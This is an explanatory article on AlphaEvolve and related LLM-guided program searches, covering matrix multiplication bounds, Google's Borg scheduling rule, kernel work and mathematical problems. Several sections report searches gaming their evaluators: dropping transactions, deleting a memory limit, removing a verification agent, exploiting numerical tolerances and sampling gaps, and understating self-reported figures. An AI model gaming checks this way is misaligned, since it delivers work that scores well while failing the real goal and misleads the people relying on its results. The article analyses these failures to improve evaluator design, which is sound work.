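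Both methods use 48 multiplications, but only AlphaEvolve's has an equivalent real-number method. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's has none.

### What the count leaves out

That equivalent addressed an objection from Ernest Davis, who had also reviewed FunSearch. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) pointed out on June 2 that the matrices in many applications contain only real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so AlphaEvolve's method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. Davis doubted that the result had any practical value or much theoretical interest.

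Later that month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). They used a symmetry of matrix multiplication. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* are invertible matrices, then multiplying *XAY*⁻¹ by *YBZ*⁻¹ gives *XABZ*⁻¹, from which *AB* is easy to recover. Each choice of *X*, *Y* and *Z* turns one method into another with the same number of terms but different coefficients. The researchers found a choice that made every coefficient a fraction. The new method works in any number system that allows division by 2. Moran and colleagues later turned this partly improvised step into a general procedure and proved that AlphaEvolve's methods have no equivalents with only whole-number coefficients.

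Davis's doubt about practical value has held up better, because a computer also has to add. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 other operations for each set of 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced that to 204, but the best version with 49 multiplications needs only 156. Applied recursively, the two take roughly these numbers of operations in total:

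- with 48 multiplications, 7.375 × *n*^2.7925
- with 49 multiplications, 5.727 × *n*^2.8074

By these formulas, the new method uses fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 24 million rows, and thus hundreds of trillions of entries. Rewriting the matrices in a different basis before multiplying lowers the constants to 5.667 and 5. The threshold then falls to about 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed for the conversion. These figures count operations, but running time also depends on how a chip moves data. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by changing how a program divides large matrices into tiles, not by using the new method.

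The methods also differ in accuracy, because computers round real numbers as they calculate and the errors accumulate through the recursion. By one measure, the bound on the error grows as *n*^2.772 for Strassen's method and *n*^2.628 for the first 48-multiplication method without complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, found a variant that lowers this to *n*^2.335. All the variants have 48 terms, so an evaluator that counts terms gives them all the same score. That evaluator measured the right thing if the goal was a shorter sum, but it was misspecified if the goal was faster or more accurate multiplication in practice.

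As of October 2026, the fewest multiplications known to suffice for 4×4 matrices was still 48 in number systems that allow division by 2, and 47 modulo 2. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve's methods as starting points for different sizes. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes a search that moves between valid methods by small changes, and reports a reduction from 67 to 66 multiplications for a 2×6 matrix times a 6×7 matrix.

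### Upper bounds and the exponent 9/4

A sum of 48 terms proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but 47 might still be possible, even if a long search fails to find a way. Nobody knows the minimum even for 3 by 3 matrices. The best known method for those uses 23 multiplications and dates from 1976, and AlphaEvolve only matched that number.

Theorists mostly study very large matrices. For large *n*, multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations, where ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is the lowest power that methods can approach. AlphaEvolve's 2.792 was far from the record. Davis noted that the best bound was already about 2.37, from methods that are useless at any practical size. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* applied the system to the exponent itself, optimizing numerical quantities within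 an intricate existing type of proof.

In October, OpenAI used a different idea to make a much larger improvement. Starting from identities for multiplying polynomials, it proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, proved the bound again for every field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends it to methods with whole-number coefficients. Unlike AlphaEvolve's score, these theorems specify which number systems they cover.

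OpenAI originally proved that fast methods exist but did not construct them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a construction that produces identities of the same kind as Strassen's. Each identity multiplies *v* by *v* matrices using *r* products, and log*ᵥ* *r* can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4.

On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2. OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A lower bound covers every possible method, including undiscovered ones, so an evaluator that scores one decomposition at a time cannot establish one, however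 long the search runs.

The theorem also leaves the 4 by 4 question open. If 4 by 4 matrices needed only *r* multiplications, recursion would give the exponent log₄ *r*. The November proof shows that no exponent can be below 9/4, so *r* must be at least 4^2.25, or 23 when rounded up, which doesn't rule out 47.

### How much the evolutionary search contributed

The 48-multiplication method is correct however AlphaEvolve found it. Whether the elaborate search was necessary is a separate question. Novikov and colleagues tested this with ablations, which are runs with one component removed. For matrix multiplication, they tried five reduced versions:

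- The model always receives the first program, so nothing evolves.
- The prompt contains no background on the problem.
- The model's own instructions do not evolve.
- Only the part of the program that measures error can change.
- A single small language model writes all the candidates.

All five did worse than the full system. The first two also did worse on a second problem, finding the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helped with these two tasks. But each result is an average of only three runs. The graphs also combine all the targets into one score and show computation only as a fraction of an unstated budget, so readers cannot tell how many multiplications each component saved or how much computation that took. Davis had asked how much human time and computation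 went into the results, how many attempts failed, and for the statements of the more than 37 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set no record.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the open-source ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, none of which involved matrix multiplication. One method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second did so on six.

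This weakens the case for ShinkaEvolve's machinery more than for AlphaEvolve's. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and they could not run AlphaEvolve because they had no access to it. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and both simple methods reached 438, while AlphaEvolve had found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more information about the problem.

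Their more important finding is that how people set up a problem can matter more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three cheaper methods matched it. When the researchers restated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints also matter. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result for packing 26 circles in all three runs with its usual expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

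*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports a similar result for larger circle packings. Its loop of about 400 lines of code ran overnight on a home computer, with Claude Fable 5.1 as the proposer. The loop keeps only the best program instead of a database of varied candidates. It set ten records for packings of between 101 and 114 circles on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. The new records exceeded the old ones by 2.4% to 5.4%, and the model costs were $27.72.

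Sander's own table shows that the starting program beat all ten records before the loop made its first paid call to the model. Those ten records must have been weak, since a simple solver beat them all. The loop then raised the combined score for 12 packing sizes from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%, so at least three quarters of the gain over the old records came from the starting program. The loop set no record on 26 or 32 circles, and the last $22.76 of the budget improved the total by only 0.02. The packings are sound, because a separate checker with zero tolerance for overlap approved each one.

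Luck also makes these systems hard to compare. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran each of three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that ranked last on a single run ranked first on the best of 40. A comparison based on one or a few runs can pick the wrong winner, which is a reason for caution about Gideoni and colleagues' test and, to a lesser extent, AlphaEvolve's ablations.

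The extra runs also exposed a fault in an evaluator. In one task, a program had to order the 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finished quickly. The evaluator checked that the order contained no repeats or invalid entries, but not that it contained all 100 transactions. The highest-scoring program from a method called AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction per workload and dropped the other 99. It scored 21,277, about four times the highest earlier score. OpenEvolve's highest-scoring program dropped about 45 of the 300 transactions, which is harder to notice, and also outscored the best program that scheduled them all.

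Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit, so a single run would have had about a 5% chance of finding it. For confinement, this means an evaluator can look reliable in a small search and fail in a larger one. The matrix multiplication evaluator did not have this weakness, because a decomposition has to match every cell of the array, including those that should contain zero.

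## Scheduling jobs in Google's data centers

A program called Borg decides which machine in Google's data centers runs each computing job. According to Novikov and colleagues, Borg now ranks machines with a rule that AlphaEvolve evolved, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule's value depends on future jobs, so nobody can verify it as exactly as a cap set or a method for multiplying matrices. Google relied on several weaker checks.

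### Stranded capacity

Each job needs processors and memory. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if it has idle processors, which engineers call stranded.

Novikov and colleagues treat the task as online bin packing, where the machines are the bins and the jobs are the items, except that each item has two sizes instead of one. For each job, Borg first finds the machines that can run it. A scoring rule then ranks them, and Borg chooses the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

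Packing jobs as tightly as possible may not be the best policy, because it leaves little room on each machine. A sudden rise in load, or a user's wrong estimate of what a job needs, can then force the scheduler to evict other jobs. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg originally used a variant of a method that does the opposite of best fit, and later used a hybrid.

### The evolved rule

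An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and arrived at this one:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, three machines would score as follows:

| Free before the job | *c* | *m* | Score | Free after the job |
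|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 processors, 8 GB |
| 8 processors, 10 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 6 processors, 2 GB |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 18 processors, 72 GB |

The second machine scores worst because the job would leave it with six free processors and hardly any memory. The terms *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* produce this result. The job needs 4 GB per processor, but the second machine has only 1.25 GB free per processor, so *m*/*c* is 4 divided by 1.25, or 3.2. On the other two machines the proportions match, so both terms equal 1 and their sum is as small as possible.

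The terms *c* and *m* give emptier machines a higher score. A machine that the job would fill exactly scores −4, below the −2.2 of the large machine. The rule therefore spreads jobs out, unlike best fit. This is compatible with the goal because free capacity is still usable as long as a machine has both processors and memory to spare.

### What each check could catch

AlphaEvolve's evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that used past snapshots of jobs and machine capacity. It would detect a rule that stranded more capacity than the old one on those jobs, but not any effect it didn't model, such as users asking for more memory after their jobs start to run differently. A search may also find rules unlike any that people had in mind when they built the simulator. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley study of similar searches,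 points out that how accurate a simulator must be depends partly on which solutions the search explores.

Google then tested the rule on recent jobs that the search had not used, which would catch a rule that suited only the older snapshots. This test is harder than the one FunSearch's packing rules passed, because Google's mix of jobs may have changed between the older and the recent data. But if the researchers used the same simulator, as seems likely, its errors would affect this test too. The test also can't show how well the rule will handle jobs in future years.

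The rule's limited role gives a firmer guarantee, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. Its output is therefore correct by construction, like FunSearch's cap sets, and even a bad rule could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. A poor rule could still choose badly among suitable machines, stranding more capacity than before or putting many copies of one service on machines that are likely to fail together. Borg's other objectives may prevent the second problem, but Novikov and colleagues do not describe them.

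The rule is seven lines of readable code. An engineer can work out its scores by hand and notice, for example, that it would divide by zero if a job requested no memory. Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues write that the code performed better than this approach and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the comparison. An engineer can see from the code how it treats one job, but not how millions of such decisions affect a fleet. The names in the published version can also mislead readers, because it calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which suggests what is left over, when they are the shares that the job takes.

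Finally, Google measured the effect after introducing the rule across all its data centers. The 0.7%, or about seven machines in every thousand, comes from these measurements, which agreed with the simulator. Measuring real machines can reveal that a simulator is inaccurate, but only after the new rule has affected real jobs, and it would miss any harm that Google did not measure. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they estimated what the old rule would have stranded, and they do not report a margin of error or the effect on waiting times and evictions.

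Limiting what the rule could do probably did more to contain possible harm than scoring it accurately. A badly wrong simulator would have wasted some of Google's capacity until the measurements exposed the problem, but it could not have made Borg put jobs on machines unable to run them.

### Kernels, a circuit and attention code

Novikov and colleagues describe three other uses inside Google, with different ways of securing correctness:

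| Part | What AlphaEvolve could change | How Google secured correctness | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Ranking of suitable machines | By construction | 0.7% of capacity recovered |
| Matrix multiplication kernel | Tile sizes | By construction | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini training time 1% shorter |
| Circuit in an AI chip | The circuit's source code | Verification methods and review by the chip's designers | Unnecessary bits removed |
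| Attention code | Code generated by a compiler | Random tests, then confirmation by experts | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |

A kernel is a program that performs one operation quickly on a particular kind of chip. One such kernel multiplies matrices on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, by dividing the matrices into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs. Google collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, ran the search on half of the shapes, and kept the other half for testing.

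A bad tile size slows the kernel but doesn't change the multiplication it performs. At most, the last digits of the result may differ, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The score was also close to the intended goal, since the researchers wanted the kernel to run quickly on TPUs and measured its running time there. If the average speedup held during training, the two percentages imply that this kernel had taken up about 4% to 5% of Gemini's training time.

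Since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidates, the faster kernel also helps Google train the models that will write future candidates. This feedback has implications for safety, but in 2025 it was weak. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said each round of improvement takes months. Ten successive reductions of 1% would shorten training by a little under 10%. As a next step, the researchers suggest improving the models more directly, by training new ones to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

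The circuit was part of the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and engineers had already optimized it heavily. AlphaEvolve had to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. However, automatic tools used later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

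AlphaEvolve also edited GPU code for attention, the operation with which a language model relates the parts of a text to one another. A compiler had generated this code, and people do not normally edit such code by hand. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Such a test can miss an error that only rare inputs trigger, and kernels (GPU programs) from other projects have passed their tests while being wrong. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This laborious check was practical because they had to examine only one program, but Novikov and colleagues do not describe how the experts did it.

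Google Cloud describes AlphaEvolve in its product overview as built for searches in which all candidates work correctly and only their performance differs. The searches for the scheduling rule and the tile sizes fit that description, but those for the circuit and the attention code did not, because a candidate could compute the wrong answer. Whether a customer's search fits depends largely on which parts of the program the customer lets the model rewrite.

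### Google's claims in 2026

When Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1% without adding new ones. Google DeepMind's impact report of May 7, 2026 described newer uses. By then, the company was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of TPUs. The system had also helped find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), in two days instead of months. In Spanner, Google's database, it had reduced write amplification (the amount of data written to storage for each unit users ask to save) by 20%.

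The impact report also quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, who calls a TPU circuit from AlphaEvolve "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. If he means the circuit from 2025, the praise seems overstated, because that circuit was a simple rewrite that other tools also found. He may mean a later one, but the report gives no details.

Another claim grew as people repeated it. The May report says that AlphaEvolve provided "insights" for new compiler strategies, and that these strategies reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. In July, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) credited the reduction to AlphaEvolve itself. InfoQ then listed it right after the Spanner result as a cut in "storage footprint", which a reader could easily mistake for a saving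 in the database.

The July announcement consists mostly of statements from customers:

- Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of a large model after testing nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.
- FM Logistic shortened warehouse routes by 10.4%.
- Kinaxis, which makes supply chain software, improved forecasting accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by over 90%, in early tests on benchmark data.
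- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, sped up its editor by 15% to 20%. Its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.
- Coolblue, an online shop, reduced the error of its sales forecasts by over 5%.

Coolblue gives the most information about its evaluator. The score combined forecast accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over the full 28, and strictly penalized forecasts that were too low, because the company wanted to avoid running out of stock. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer and checked each candidate's numerical accuracy, but reported no speedup and called the work a first step.

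As InfoQ notes, these figures all come from Google or its customers, and nobody has published an independent benchmark, though the figures may well be right. The announcement also mentions no failed searches, so it is better evidence that companies find the system useful than of how often it works or how large its gains typically are.

### The Berkeley studies

Researchers outside Google have used open-source systems to test the method on similar problems. Cheng and colleagues extended the work in an earlier paper, *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), to ten problems in networking, databases and cloud computing. They used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, and ran each setup three times with 100 rounds per run. Each run cost at most about $30.

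The largest gain came in load balancing for mixture-of-experts models, language models divided into many smaller networks called experts. A program has to decide how many copies of each expert to make and which GPU should hold each copy. The evolved program balanced the load as well as an unpublished program from a leading AI company, and took 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5. On another problem, sending data cheaply between clouds, none of the systems improved on the best published method. Most of the scores came from simulators, and the paper is inconsistent in places, giving the gain in scheduling database transactions as both 34% and 60%.

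Cheng and colleagues argue that research on computer performance suits this method because correctness is easy to check. One can simply test, for example, whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. Yet several of their own evaluators omitted checks of this kind, and the search exploited the gaps:

- In the mixture-of-experts problem, a candidate got a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.
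- In a problem about placing language models on GPUs, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. It then caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit.
- In the data transfer problem, a candidate cut costs by 90% by not sending some of the data.
- In a problem about a team of AI agents that write software, the score fell with each failure in the team's work, including failures of verification. The search removed the agent responsible for verification.

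The share of programming tasks completed, which was measured separately, exposed the last exploit. The original team completed 40% and an earlier evolved version 53%, but the team without a verifier completed only 30%. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that if a proxy for the goal is badly weighted, a search will improve the proxy at the goal's expense. It recommends giving the proxy so little weight that it can only break ties. That advice could have helped here if the score had included the share of tasks completed, but the score counted only failures.

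The GPU example is especially close to Borg because both tasks involve placing work on machines with limited memory. Borg enforces the limit outside the evolved rule, whereas the Berkeley setup let the model rewrite the whole file, including the limit. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits instead of full rewrites, which they describe as enforcing "correctness by construction". The location of an edit probably matters more than its size, because even a small edit can delete a memory limit if the model may change that part of the file.

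They also recommend varied test data to prevent overfitting, and cite an experiment in which a narrow training set made a cloud scheduling rule worse on new data. The advice is sensible, but this experiment is weak support for it, because they describe the results with 3% of the training data and with all of it as similar in their appendix.

### Weaknesses the scores did not show

*AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reports a systematic search for such problems. The researchers, at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University, evolved 30 programs for five of the tasks that the Berkeley group had studied, using three search systems and two language models. Their tool, also called AIChilles, runs an evolved program and the original human-written one on the same inputs. It searches for valid inputs on which the evolved program crashes, uses much more time or memory,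 or gives a worse result.

It found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 correctness and 6 the quality of the result. One evolved program for mixture-of-experts models assigned copies in batches of up to 20 and assumed there would be at least as many experts as copies in a batch. With 8 experts and 288 copies, it read past the end of its list and crashed. The original program avoided this problem because it assigned one copy at a time. For placing models on GPUs, one search replaced 45 lines of code with 456. The new program scored higher on the benchmark, but its running time grew much faster with the number of GPUs. A busy system could end up using an outdated placement while the program computed a new one.

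Warning the model in the prompt about these weaknesses did not prevent them. Zhou and colleagues then put AIChilles inside the loop of one search system, AdaEvolve, and heavily penalized every candidate in which it found a weakness. The gain over the human-written program fell from 19% to zero for placing models on GPUs, and from 49% to 3.9% for transaction scheduling. But for mixture-of-experts models the gain rose from about 12% to 21%, so making programs more robust does not always reduce their performance.

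A single valid input with a slightly worse result is enough to count as one of the 49 weaknesses, and a company might gladly accept such a weakness in exchange for better results on its usual work. The researchers relied on an AI agent to infer which inputs were valid, though they tested its answers by running the original program. When AIChilles finds no weakness in a program, another search might still find one.

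Borg's rule avoids some of these failures because it does only a fixed amount of arithmetic for each machine, so it cannot become slow or fill up memory as the 456-line program could. It probably strands more capacity than the old rule did on some mixes of jobs. Novikov and colleagues do not report searching for such mixes, and outsiders cannot search for them without Google's simulator and data.

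## Sixty-seven mathematical problems and the loopholes in their evaluators

Outsiders can read many of the evaluators from a large mathematical study, though they cannot test the one behind Borg's rule. Four mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems between January and late May 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The four were Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) has a page on each problem and, for many, the prompt, the scoring code and the final programs. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, draws on this repository. Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", their term for how their evaluators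 went wrong.

### Twenty-three improvements

The problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and some already had complete solutions. Most involve finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. The researchers used AlphaEvolve mainly for bounds that a single example can prove, just as the 512-point cap set proved a bound. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most.

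AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. The outcomes include these:

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most points in a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Most points in a 10×10×10 grid with no five on a sphere or plane | 27 | 28 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 | 2.912 | 2.895 |
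| Longest list of +1s and −1s in which sums over every *d*-th term stay within 2 of zero | 1,160 | 380 |

Matching a known result is the best possible outcome for a solved problem, but it may show little about the search. For several classical inequalities, the model guessed the right function within a step or two, probably because the answer was in its training data. Where AlphaEvolve did improve on known results, the gains were modest. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of them in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each and was not expert in many of the fields. Mathematicians have already surpassed some of these results. AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound in a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones.

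AlphaEvolve disproved no major conjecture. *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025), a blog post about the study, gives two possible reasons. The conjectures may be true, or AlphaEvolve may have tried only the obvious constructions that others had already tried and not reported. Tao still sees value in recording such failures. In a statement for Google DeepMind (2026), he says mathematicians can now quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples before trying to prove it.

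Ernest Davis had asked which problems Google DeepMind tried without success. Georgiev and colleagues answer him for this study by reporting on every problem they attempted, however briefly. They mostly chose problems that suited the method, so eight failures in 67 is not a general failure rate.

Advice in the prompt also made a large difference. On the problem in the last row of the table, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms without hints, and 380 in the same time after the researchers suggested making the term at position *mn* at least approximately equal to the product of the terms at *m* and *n*. The choice of language model mattered less on an easy problem. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

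### Programs that work for every size

The researchers normally used search mode, in which each program searches for an improvement on the best object found so far. Early programs tend to search broadly, and later ones tend to refine the best object. The final object may come from a long chain of programs, which makes the process hard to interpret, but people can still study the object itself.

In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, the program has to produce a good object for any given size *n*. The evaluator averages the program's scores over many sizes. The prompt can show the model its best solutions for small *n* so that it might spot a pattern. Showing fewer examples often worked better, perhaps because this encouraged simpler ideas.

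This mode produced the study's best example of a result that goes beyond its score. The problem concerns points with *d* coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1, with arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. In the 3-by-3 grid from the cap set example, lines run in four directions, and the smallest Kakeya set has seven of the nine points.

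For three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The set it gives has *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points, which for *p* = 5 is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement lies only in what follows them. The researchers established the result in four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule, and the evaluator measured the sets it produced for many large primes.
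2. Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, derived the formula for the size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the measured sizes for several primes.
4. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, translated the proof into Lean.

The evaluator could test only some primes, but the proof, which is public, covers infinitely many. Here the formal proof came after the search, although other systems use one as the score.

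This sequence failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. They first believed the construction was a clear improvement, but then found essentially the same one in a paper by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. Tao says it is unclear whether AlphaEvolve found the idea independently or the model had learned it in training.

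A low-scoring construction can also be useful. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional examples of Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, were worse than purely random ones. Tao combined the two ideas and obtained a set better than either.

In October 2025, another group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search the network of all possible orderings of *n* items for parts with a high d-invariant, a measure of complexity. Quanta Magazine reports that the system produced about 50 lines of code overnight. Jordan Ellenberg, who had also found the symmetry in FunSearch's code, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when *n* was a power of 2. By analyzing the program, the group discovered enormous higher-dimensional cubes inside the network, which the score did not measure and nobody had been looking for.

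### Distances that are almost equal

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample, a polygon in which every corner has four others at an equal distance. Tao writes that the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve quickly exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

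A small calculation shows why this passes. Suppose the evaluator tolerates differences of up to one billionth. Put four corners at (0, 0), (0, *s*), (0, 2*s*) and (0, 3*s*), and four more directly opposite, at (1, 0), (1, *s*), (1, 2*s*) and (1, 3*s*). Moving the middle corners outward by a much smaller amount makes the polygon properly convex. The distance from (0, 0) to (1, *ks*) is √(1 + *k*²*s*²), or about 1 + *k*²*s*²/2. For *s* = 0.00001, the four distances are:

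- 1
- 1.00000000005
- 1.0000000002
- 1.00000000045

They differ by less than half a billionth, and the distances from the other corners differ by no more than that. The evaluator would accept the polygon, although none of its corners has four others at exactly the same distance.

A smaller tolerance would not help, because the search could make *s* smaller. Georgiev and colleagues changed the score instead. They scaled every polygon to the same size, measured how far the four most similar distances at a corner were from their average, and divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. In the example, the error at (0, 0) is about 2.75*s*² and the shortest side is *s*, so the result is about 2.75 however small *s* becomes. Dividing by the side without squaring it would give about 2.75*s*, which would still reward squeezing the corners together. With the new score, AlphaEvolve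 found only polygons in which every corner has three others at an equal distance, and mathematicians already knew that such polygons exist.

### Exact numbers and intervals

Evaluators often need a tolerance because computers usually round numbers to about 16 digits. In this floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so an exact test would wrongly place the point (0.1, 0.3) off the line *y* = *x* + 0.2. A tolerance corrects this mistake but also accepts points slightly off the line.

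Exact arithmetic avoids both problems by working with whole numbers and fractions. One of the 67 problems asks how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines. The researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts are fractions, so the evaluator could check each case exactly. This restriction excludes some valid arrangements. The matrix multiplication evaluator had a similar limitation.

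Another repair Tao recommends is interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds them outward at every step. The true value always lies between the limits, so if one interval is entirely above another, its number is certainly larger. This works well for showing that two circles do not overlap, but it cannot normally show that two distances are equal, because the intervals could also overlap if the distances differed slightly.

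Sometimes mathematicians can prove that an exact solution exists close to an approximate one. For the kissing number, AlphaEvolve reduced the total overlap between spheres to less than about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for such a proof. For spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere where certain formulas have the same average as over the whole sphere, the evaluator accepted errors below 10⁻⁸. Georgiev and colleagues left it to future work to prove that exact designs exist nearby, so their improvements on that problem are precise but unproved candidates.

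Exact checks are also slower. For the uncertainty inequality, the researchers tried a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used fractions. As with partial credit, the fast evaluator can guide the search if only results that pass the slow one are accepted, though the search may waste time on candidates that later fail.

### Gaps between the sample points

On the first problem the team attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search always ended with highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. For example, if an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and a function equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else, the evaluator would estimate its area as 1, although the true area is 0.

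Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. The area is then a sum of rectangles, which the evaluator can compute without sampling. They used this setup on similar problems and improved the earlier bounds.

In other experiments, AlphaEvolve chose how finely the evaluator should sample. Tao reports that this worked well, provided the score allowed for the largest error the sampling might cause. Without such a safeguard, letting a candidate supply a number that affects its own score is risky. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for programs that decide what to keep in a cache. Each program had to report how much extra data it stored about each item, and the model consistently understated the amount. This was part of the reason the evaluator credited the evolved programs with gains of 3% to 5.1% over a simple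 first-in, first-out rule.

Another evaluator filled the gaps between points in the candidate's favor. The problem was to find the smallest share of triples of vertices that must form triangles in a large graph, given the share of pairs joined by an edge. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made up mostly of arcs that bulge upward. Each candidate supplied 100 graphs, and each graph gave one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area below them, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize.

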